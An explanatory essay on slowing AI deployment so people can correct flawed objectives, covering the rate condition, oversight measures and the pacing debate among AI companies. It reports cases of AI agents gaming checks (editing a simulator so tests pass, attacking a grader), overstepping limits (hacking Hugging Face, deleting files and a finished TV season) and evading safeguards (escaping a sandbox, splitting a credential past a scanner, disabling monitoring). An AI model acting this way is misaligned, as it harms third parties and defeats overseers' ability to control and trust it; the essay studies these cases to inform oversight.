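# Slowing AI deployment so that people can correct its objectives

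## Incomplete objectives and the speed at which people can correct them

When people give a machine a goal that leaves out some of what they care about, the machine can change the world faster than they can notice and correct the omission. Slowing AI deployment is a proposed remedy. A company can limit how fast it builds and releases more capable models, release a system to a small group before a large one, cap how long an AI agent (a program that carries out a series of actions on its own) works before a person checks it, or require a person to approve certain actions in advance. Each of these measures gives up some of the benefit of a faster system, so the case for it depends on how much the extra time helps people correct the goal.

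The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the classic statement of this problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued that, contrary to a common belief at the time, humans cannot always interfere with a machine they built, because people and machines work on different time scales. People may in principle be able to understand anything a machine does, but only after it has finished, when criticism no longer helps. A driver can see a wall, brake, and still hit it. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may be bankrupted by a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

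People with a working off switch may still lack the information they need to decide when to use it. Wiener compared people in charge of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because they cannot sense the position of their own limbs. Wiener concluded that people had better be sure of a machine's purpose before they start it if its action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to intervene".

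The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied in the same journal that September. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them. This is true of the bottle factory, but it does not help the owner, because the factory carries out exactly the instruction it received. Wiener's argument holds even if the machine has no will, as long as its instruction is incomplete and it acts too fast for people to correct it.

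### What an incomplete objective does

An AI's objective is incomplete, or a proxy, when it leaves out some of what people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models mathematically what happens when an AI pursues such an objective. In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people prefer more of each, but a resource constraint prevents them from having more of everything. People can name only some of the attributes in the objective, and the AI (the "robot" in the paper) then changes the state step by step to increase what they named.

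Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content, and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the model limits the sum of the four squares to at most 100. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being high. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. Overall utility rises at first, but soon levels off and then falls as the system takes attention away from diversity and well-being to gain a little more of the other two. Whichever pair of attributes the designers choose, utility eventually drops below its starting level.

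Something similar happens when developers train chatbots to maximize scores that stand in for users' satisfaction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a typical pattern in which performance on the true objective improves and then declines, while the score keeps rising.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, a machine pursuing any fixed incomplete objective will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low. This holds whichever attributes people include in the objective and whatever optimization algorithm the machine runs. The first condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either physically impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall a long way. If the first condition fails, harm is no longer guaranteed, because there is some incomplete objective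 that the machine can pursue forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The first condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. An attribute's sensitivity measures these returns in the model. It is the utility people gain from a little more of the attribute, divided by how much of the constraint that increase uses up, or roughly how much people care about the attribute right now. When sensitivity shrinks toward zero as an attribute such as ad revenue grows, each further unit is worth less and takes more away from everything else, so a trade that was worthwhile at the start stops being worthwhile.

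The theorem is about the long run and does not predict when the harm will occur. It also applies only to worlds that meet its conditions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out more generally that not every proxy becomes harmful and that stronger optimization does not always give people less of what they really want; the result depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

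*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that designers can avoid these problems by writing a better objective at the outset, as Wiener advised. It considers fixed objectives that score outcomes and a machine capable enough to maximize them. Under the paper's conditions, an objective that avoids catastrophe would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people want. In the paper's example, a coding agent runs an electricity grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Designers can patch any such failure once they have found it, but they cannot list all of them beforehand. The proof relies on a strong assumption, that knowing the value of one outcome (or one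 cluster of similar outcomes) reveals nothing about the value of others. Even allowing for that, revising the objective after seeing its effects looks more promising than perfecting it in advance.

### The rate condition

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model by letting people review the machine at regular intervals of length δ (delta). At each review, people see everything that has happened so far, then switch the machine off, keep its objective, or give it a new one. Unless it is switched off, the machine optimizes its current objective until the next review.

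By itself this achieves very little. In the worst case, the machine gains a tiny amount of an attribute named in its objective by destroying a vast amount of one that isn't. The objective allows this trade because its value still rises, and the damage can exceed any limit in any length of time, however short. People who must allow for such a machine can guarantee themselves no better than zero gain, which they get by switching it off immediately (Proposition 3).

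Further results from the model require an "efficient robot", one that does not waste resources. Such a robot may still reduce content diversity, but only to raise revenue or engagement. More exactly, it chooses a move only if no other feasible move would score at least as well on the objective while disturbing no attribute more and at least one attribute less.

Theorem 3 concerns small moves from the current state. Suppose people name the attributes they care about most at that state, meaning those with the highest sensitivities, and weight them as they really value them there. Then every efficient move within some neighbourhood of the state that raises the objective also raises true utility. In such moves, the machine exchanges things people value less for things they value more. The benefit of the exchange grows in proportion to the distance moved, while the error from values shifting along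 the way grows with the square of the distance, so the benefit is larger for short moves.

The machine must also stay inside the neighbourhood until the next review. Let ε (epsilon) be an upper limit on its speed, counting movement in all attributes together. Between two reviews the state can then travel no farther than ε times δ. If every state within that distance lies inside the neighbourhood, the state must be better at the end of the interval than at the start. This result is Proposition 4. Its requirement is the rate condition, under which an AI must change the world slowly enough, relative to the time between human corrections, for each correction to arrive before harm sets in. People can repeat this over successive intervals, naming new attributes at each review as their priorities shift. The proposition guarantees improvement, not the best possible state, and the guarantee no longer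 holds once the attributes at the top of the list, including the first one people have no room to name, all matter equally.

Because the condition limits a product, people can meet it by shrinking either factor. They can review more often or slow the machine.

Reviewing more often has limits. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems, proposes measuring "time-to-review-and-patch", the total time from an agent's action to an automated flag, then to a person's review, and then to a fix. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to look three minutes later. The company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. Faster detection could not have shortened those 2.5 hours, which made up almost all of the delay. Review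 capacity is also limited. At Anthropic, people review about 50 transcripts of agents' work a week, so an incident that raised 5,000 flags would take them about two years to clear at that rate. Companies could surely work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not a hundred times faster, and when people cannot speed up enough, the remaining remedy is to slow the AI.

### A worked example

In a world with two attributes, A and B, utility is A + B, and A² + B² has a limit of 100. The world starts at A = 2 and B = 9.8, for a utility of 11.8, and people can name one attribute. They name A, which is the right choice because its sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of the limit used, is about five times that of B at the start.

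An efficient machine now gives up B to gain A, staying at the limit of what is possible. Utility rises until A and B are equal, at A = 7.07, where it peaks at 14.1. Beyond that point, each additional unit of A requires giving up more than one unit of B, so utility falls. It returns to its starting value at A = 9.8 and drops to 10 at A = 10, where B = 0.

So people have until A = 7.07 to revise the objective, and here the right revision is to stop. If A grows by 0.1 a day, they have about 50 days. If it grows by 1 a day, they have about 5. Suppose they look once a week:

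| Growth of A per day | Days until A reaches 7.07 | Utility at the first weekly review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51 | 12.3 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 13.9 |
| 0.72 | 7 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 5 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 10.0 |

A weekly review is safe only below about 0.72 a day. At 1 a day people arrive late and have lost part of the gain. At 2 a day A hits its ceiling on the fourth day, and by the review people are worse off than if they had never switched the machine on. (Proposition 4 is a little stricter than the table, because its speed limit also counts the movement of B.)

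Delays after a review also lower the safe speed. If people hold a review every seven days but need three more days to agree on a change and put it into effect, the machine runs for ten days on the old objective, and the safe speed drops from 0.72 to 0.51.

If people don't revise a machine's objective, slowing the machine only postpones the loss. At 0.1 a day, A still reaches 10 on day 80 if nobody checks the objective. Slowing the machine is useful when people spend the extra days finding out what they left out of the objective.

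### What the guarantee rests on

Proposition 4 requires that people know, at every review, what they care about most in the world as it then stands. This is a lot to ask for the recommender, because its designers left out community well-being when they could hardly measure it, and reviewers face the same difficulty. If a decline in well-being takes a year to show, a weekly review is in effect a yearly one. People can also look for problems and miss them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would have exposed the fault. The need to detect omissions seems to be the weakest point in the argument for slowing deployment, since extra time helps with those people can detect but does very little about the rest.

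Reviews in the model also take no effort and are evenly spaced. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) more realistically assumes that a person can inspect only some stages of an AI's work and that each inspection takes effort. People then have to decide where to inspect the work as well as how often.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require that the AI let people change its objective, but they do not show how to ensure this. If an AI blocked changes, the interval between corrections would be infinite, and no speed above zero would satisfy the rate condition. The requirement matters in practice, since Pistillo and colleagues note that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled.

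The machine must also not waste resources. Real agents sometimes do, and then the worst case of Proposition 3 applies again. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code allegedly destroyed a developer's work at a rate of more than 450 files a second. Such a loss is sudden rather than gradual, so hourly reviews would have been as useless as weekly ones.

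Irreversible harm complicates the argument when people misjudge the neighbourhood and overshoot. Read strictly, Proposition 4 does not require anyone to undo anything, because every interval ends better than it began. But in the worked example, people who arrive at A = 9 can recover the peak only if A can turn back into B, by telling the machine to pursue B for a while. Otherwise they stay at 13.4 for good. If people cannot reverse a mistake, they need to know the safe speed beforehand instead of discovering it by trial, and the size of the neighbourhood depends on the preferences they have failed to write down. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a permanent loss in which an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season, and the show could not air.

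The theory of machine learning has the same difficulty. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal guarantees rely on trying every possible behavior, which is a poor plan when some errors are irreversible. They instead let the learner ask a mentor for help and apply the answer to similar situations. They prove that the learner's shortfall in performance and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it has been running, so it needs help less and less often. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), explains that ordinary guarantees are inadequate here because they drive only the average chance of catastrophe per step toward zero, and catastrophe can still be nearly certain over a long enough run. With a mentor to ask, the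 total chance goes to zero. Both results depend on a mentor who gives good answers. Both also place the check before the learner acts, whereas the rate condition alone would leave it until afterwards.

Another way to restrain an AI is to limit what it can achieve, not just how fast it can achieve it. Marklund and colleagues prove that when the objective is fixed and flawed, limiting an AI's capability to the right level can produce better outcomes than having no AI, while too much capability leads to catastrophe. They expect that continually updating the objective would do better than fixing it once, but leave open when this would be enough to avert catastrophe. The guarantee in Proposition 4 therefore applies only to one fairly favorable model, in which the world changes smoothly and people's preferences don't change.

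### Four ways to slow a system down

In practice, nobody sets ε directly. Companies and governments have four main measures, each acting on a different part of the model.

A staged rollout releases a system to successively larger groups, with a decision at each stage to continue, stop or withdraw it. This limits how much of the world the system affects. If a recommender would move A by 1 a day across all users, releasing it to a tenth of them would move A by about 0.1 a day, and people would have 50 days instead of 5 to correct its objective. This calculation assumes that harm grows with the number of users, so it does not apply to the lost television season, where a single user was enough to cause the harm.

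An autonomy limit caps what an AI agent may do, or how long it may run, before a person checks, which limits how much the agent can change between checks. A cap on steps holds up better than a cap on hours as agents get faster, because a faster agent reaches it sooner. Short limits are common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a survey of 86 deployed agent systems, 68% of which run at most ten steps before a person intervenes. But the number of steps is a crude measure of how much an agent has changed, since a single deletion can have a much larger effect than ten edits to a draft.

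Human sign-off is a rule that a named person must approve an action before it takes effect. It stops the machine at chosen steps and does not slow it elsewhere. Because the check comes first, sign-off suits jumps and irreversible harm better than any other measure. In *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development*, Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues (2026) describe why a later review is not always a substitute. An agent picks a software component, then writes code and tests that depend on it. By the time a developer looks, changing the component means redoing much of the work. Stopping the agent too early is also a problem, since the developer may not yet know enough to decide. Sign-off also works only for steps that people have chosen in advance. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several for AI companies, including approving a costly training run, deploying a model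 and weakening the oversight of agents.

Deployment pacing is a deliberate limit on how fast companies build more capable models, use them internally, or release them. (Reichel and colleagues use "deliberate pacing" more narrowly, for adjusting when an agent working on software proceeds and when it waits.) Leaders of AI companies and independent researchers have recently called for pacing in this wider sense. The machine's top speed is constant in the model, but in reality new AI models raise it, and pacing limits how fast it grows. If the speed in the worked example doubled from 0.72 to 1.44 a day, people would have to review twice a week to stay safe, and if it doubled again, about every other day. The growth can be quick. Pistillo and colleagues report that between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that its AI leads, with people supervising,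 rose from under 1% to 26%. Pacing does not slow systems already in use, but it gives people time to get faster at correcting them before the next increase. If people do not use that time, pacing will only delay when the next model breaks the rate condition.

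## The case for slowing AI, by pacing it or by stopping it

People who want to slow AI agree that it is becoming more capable faster than people are learning to correct it. Some would keep building, but only as fast as safety research and oversight can keep up. Others would stop building more capable models until researchers know how to do it safely.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes three abilities that bear on this choice. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much danger a given step involves. Capability restraint is the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. In terms of the rate condition, a slowdown by itself provides only restraint, which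 limits the AI's speed. Safety progress makes people's corrections quicker and better, and risk evaluation lets people estimate what speed is safe.

Carlsmith's basic argument for restraint is that safety progress takes time, and if people have too little of it before they build the next, more powerful AI, that AI may destroy them. AI systems can do much of the safety research, but they need time for it too. Opponents of restraint can deny that people could realistically face such a shortage of time. If they admit that it could happen, Carlsmith argues, their plan for that situation is to die. They might still reply that restraint would fail just when people needed it, a worry that Carlsmith shares to some degree.

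### Keep building, but more slowly

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and several founders of Anthropic.

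The signatories ask for the means to slow down because each company and country is under heavy pressure not to do so alone. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes". The request leaves open whether anyone should use them, so people with quite different views could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race that the world must coordinate to slow. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted to establish that coordination might become necessary, and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The long list of names is good evidence that people inside the industry want to be able to slow down, but weaker evidence that they want to do it now.

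By September one signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026), had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under this kind of pacing, companies would continue training but take adequate time to align each model (to make it pursue what people intend) and to safeguard it, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, agreed the same day in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, wrote that Amodei was right, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

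Amodei gives two reasons for the change of mind. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of this process, and that the process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other reason is an incident at OpenAI, which was testing thousands of agents on computers that were supposed to have no internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, describes how agents spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate the attack. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, counts about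 1,200 agents involved in some way, roughly 700 of which took part in the attack. At least twenty questioned in their written reasoning whether to join in this or other cheating. Three considered warning people, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

Amodei adds that the targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and that the agents also tried to break into the grader that scored their work. Their score was a proxy that did not account for attacks on other companies. The incident did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of more capable agents behaving the same way could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That forecast depends on the recent acceleration continuing, but the incident is already evidence that agents can misbehave together.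 Amodei says that milder incidents have occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

### Why extra time might be worth more now

An open letter in 2023 called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what researchers would do with it. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, and could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree. He compares studying dangerous AI through those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in revealing ways, so researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that even one or two extra years of alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

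Extra time would also let the public deliberate about how to use AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Wiener's problem of mismatched time scales applies to legislatures as well as to factory owners.

The argument that researchers can learn a lot from current models supports a full stop about as well as it supports pacing, since researchers could keep studying those models while nobody built new ones. The preference for pacing therefore needs other reasons, which Amodei gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe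 otherwise.

### The three steps

The September plan begins with embedded evaluators. Each company developing frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached, would give a team of outsiders roughly the access employees have. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them. The precedent is bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others and has since begun working with evaluators. Its own reports already run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

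Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other complies. Amodei does not insist on this order, and expects some steps to be much harder than others.

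The step Anthropic has taken on its own improves risk evaluation but does not directly slow anything. Restraint would come from the agreements between companies and governments. In November Amodei outlined legislation that would provide some of that restraint. It would include risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement by making companies wait before using a new model to improve later ones. The government could also block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

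### Why others would stop

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver can hardly see an outstretched hand, doesn't know where the edge is, and is going 90 km/h. Häggström took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but he thinks the driver needs to stop. He revised the 50 to 85 because of the November essay, in which Anthropic offered to try a 14-day waiting period.

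The comparison works because a slower car is safer only if the driver can see the edge in time to brake. At 50 km/h a car needs more than 20 metres to stop, and this driver can see less than one, so slowing down only delays the fall. Amodei would have to answer that the fog is thinning, because researchers are learning from the models they build and evaluators are about to learn more. Much depends on how thick the fog still is, and Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, cites Amodei's own acknowledgement that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

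Häggström also rejects making restraint depend on competitors. Anthropic would like longer waiting periods but will not adopt them without assurance that its rivals will do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid it. He therefore wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. A unilateral stop might not delay anything, however, since rivals might carry on.

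Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. This holds even if the rules are badly designed, because bad rules usually slow AI by accident, which is the less harmful mistake.

A rough calculation shows that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh a year of lost benefits. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would end death and that a one-year stop would postpone this by a year. The stop would then lead to 60 million more deaths, a terrible loss. It would still save more people than it killed, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The stop would not lower that chance if researchers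 wasted the year, and could raise it if a less careful developer took the lead. Grace's argument is therefore strong against the worry about lost benefits but much weaker against the worry about rivals.

Some people fear that a stop would become permanent. Grace finds this as odd as a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is so valuable, people are unlikely to forget about it. There is some reason to doubt this, since Italy closed its last nuclear power reactors in 1990 and still has none running. But Italy is one country that gave up one source of electricity, while a permanent stop would require the whole world to give up AI.

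There is also a case for stopping later, when more capable AI could help researchers during the pause. But people would have to recognize the right moment and stop quickly. Governments that had never halted AI development would be trying it for the first time when a failure would do the most harm.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has the most detailed plan for stopping. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, explains that the group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race, while trying to slow China down. The group's advice would then be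 fairly close to pacing, unlike Häggström's.

### Where the two views part

Much of the dispute is about how much time safety requires. Amodei expects a large benefit from one or two extra years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, because even if AI speeds up their work, researchers are not within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). Both could be right, since two years of good research might cut a 20% risk to 5%, which would be a large benefit but still leave an appalling risk. But the two do disagree, because Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

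Whether one country can slow down alone depends largely on how much time safety requires. A country that leads by one year can slow down by about a year before a rival catches up, or somewhat longer if it can also slow the rival. If safety requires a year, a domestic slowdown may be enough. If it requires ten, a domestic slowdown is not enough, so Lifland thinks an international deal will probably be necessary. Amodei also wants international coordination, as the last of his three steps. Lifland infers from how seldom the November essay mentions other countries that Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown would be enough to make the risk very small, but Amodei does not say this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports a more modest claim, that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

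The deepest disagreement is over whether developers can build AI safely at all. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they understand its inner workings, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that developing AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, agrees that carelessness makes things worse and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei gives no argument for the claim that good practice and moderate caution will also be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for that.

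Amodei's remark about bacteria also applies to today's models. If researchers learned little about the models of 2026 by studying those of 2023, they may learn little about superintelligent models by studying today's. They have some reason to expect better, because current models already act as agents, cheat and coordinate, and their successors will presumably be able to do the same. Nobody yet knows how much of what researchers learn from current models will apply to superintelligent ones.

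The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. The AI Futures Project would prevent anyone from building AI that could end humanity until people knew with high confidence how to build it safely. When the evidence is unclear, as it is now, only Anthropic's rule permits building.

### A sympathizer's doubts

Carlsmith thinks that a wiser and better coordinated civilization would substantially restrain AI as it neared transformative power, even if that delayed the benefits. It is less clear whether real governments could do this well. They do have one strong means of control, because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain. Controlling algorithms is much harder, because research on them is difficult to monitor. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside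 governments' control can produce more capable AI, so a slowdown may become less stable the longer it lasts.

Halting progress is also simpler than managing it. An international body that only forbids new models has one rule to enforce. If it also supports safety research and approves new models once they are safe enough, it must evaluate them. Carlsmith expects this to be difficult without sharing algorithms and other secrets among countries that distrust one another. Governments could begin with a halt and decide later how to support research and approve models, but they would have to decide quickly if some AI development continued despite the halt.

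Some forms of restraint could leave the world worse off. Carlsmith worries most that international control would concentrate power and centralize AI development, and that democracies would unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. A badly judged slowdown might provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. It could also create an overhang, where progress builds up during the slowdown and arrives in a rush once it ends, before society has adapted. People would then have less time between corrections just when AI was changing the world fastest.

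## The case against slowing AI, from correction in use and from competition

Carlsmith treats an overhang as the risk of a badly judged slowdown, but others think even a careful slowdown is likely to backfire. They make two arguments, neither of which depends on AI being safe. Some argue that using a system is how people discover what its objective left out, so delaying the system also delays the corrections. Others argue that whoever slows down alone gives the lead to someone less careful, while everyone waits longer for the benefits.

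### Learning from use

Because designers cannot foresee every omission, supporters of iterative deployment want companies to release successive versions early, so that real use shows what to correct. After two years of giving outside developers access to GPT-3 and later models, OpenAI, the best-known supporter, reported that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. The misuse it found was often different from the misuse it had feared most. If it had delayed release to prepare for the misuse it expected, it would have spent part of that time preparing for the wrong things.

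In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI based a general policy for approaching AGI (AI systems generally smarter than humans) on this experience. It preferred a gradual transition to a sudden one, which would let people experience each system's benefits and drawbacks, write rules, and work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". It also hoped to avoid situations where people have only one chance to get things right.

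Suppose a company's models improve by one step a month. If it releases a model every month, users discover a fault that first appears at step three while the model can still do little damage. If it releases once a year, they discover the same fault in a much more capable model. This is a strong argument against holding back releases while training continues, but a much weaker one against slowing training too, because the next release then need not be a larger jump.

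By 2025 OpenAI had a fuller theory, set out in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, which meant people would have to practice by treating weak systems with outsized caution. OpenAI did this in 2019 when it at first withheld the text generator GPT-2. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If each system resembles the last, using current systems prepares people well for later ones, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The theory fails wherever a new model can do something dangerous that no earlier model could. OpenAI accepts that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones, and that it may have to restrict some models to trusted users or closed settings.

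Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*, he says OpenAI released GPT-2 in increments and shared what it learned at each stage, much as iterative deployment recommends. If so, a company can follow iterative deployment and still move slowly by waiting as long as it needs at each stage.

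The best recent evidence for learning from use comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they hit a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one test, it was told to post results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), then posted the results on a public website, following the benchmark's instructions for entrants. In another case, a scanner blocked it from using a login credential, so it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces, and reassembled them later.

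OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI recreated some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and what they missed was minor. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

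So people found an omission through use and corrected it before a wider release. But the first users were few, and OpenAI stopped the model while it made the repairs, so the episode supports staged rollouts and pauses as much as it supports correction through use. Another correction came too late, because although OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, other entrants had already seen the model's method and used it to set new records.

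### OpenAI's move toward pacing

The attack on Hugging Face was harder for iterative deployment to address, because the agents carried it out before any release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing the agents' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. Limiting the number of users does not limit the harm when a model can escape from a test.

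In August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had temporarily slowed the scaling of its models. It had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. Besides the attack, it cited early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. The new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to research, and monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

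In September, OpenAI's chief scientist went further. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that if developers cannot meet a safety standard without slowing capability growth, the standard should come first. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Altman also said pacing is not the same as stopping, and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress.

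By the end of that month, OpenAI wanted evidence of safety much earlier in a model's life. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

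This is a large change of emphasis but not quite a reversal. In 2023 OpenAI had already written that it would significantly change its plans if the risks of deployment outweighed the benefits, and that leading developers might at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power for new models. It still believes that researchers need capable AI to learn how to align it. Pachocki points out that training on human feedback and monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning grew out of general progress in AI. So OpenAI now favors slowing down in some circumstances, but it would be reluctant to stop for long.

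It may also struggle to get others to join in. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would soon learn how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree.

### Who takes the lead

A company that slows down alone does not slow its rivals. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed for this with a clause, quoted in Fortune (2025), that lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics understandably objected, since such a clause lets the least careful developer lower everyone's standards. But a company that loses its customers because it kept its standards may not make the world much safer either.

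The writer Scott Alexander prefers a global pause but takes the worry about rivals seriously. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the idea that careful companies must stop unilaterally whatever others do. A careful company with a six-month lead can use it up only once. If it stops today, it can spend those six months studying today's models. If it waits until its AI is on the brink of superintelligence, it will have much better AI assistants and can study systems much closer to the ones it needs to align. Alexander admits that this is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan if nobody can arrange a global pause in time. The plan requires the company to recognize the brink and stop there, even with a rival close behind.

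In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) replies that a unilateral pause need not be unconditional. A company could stop capability research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. It would then risk losing only as much of its lead as the length of the pause. Irving says the difficulty is that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and companies seldom act on such evidence.

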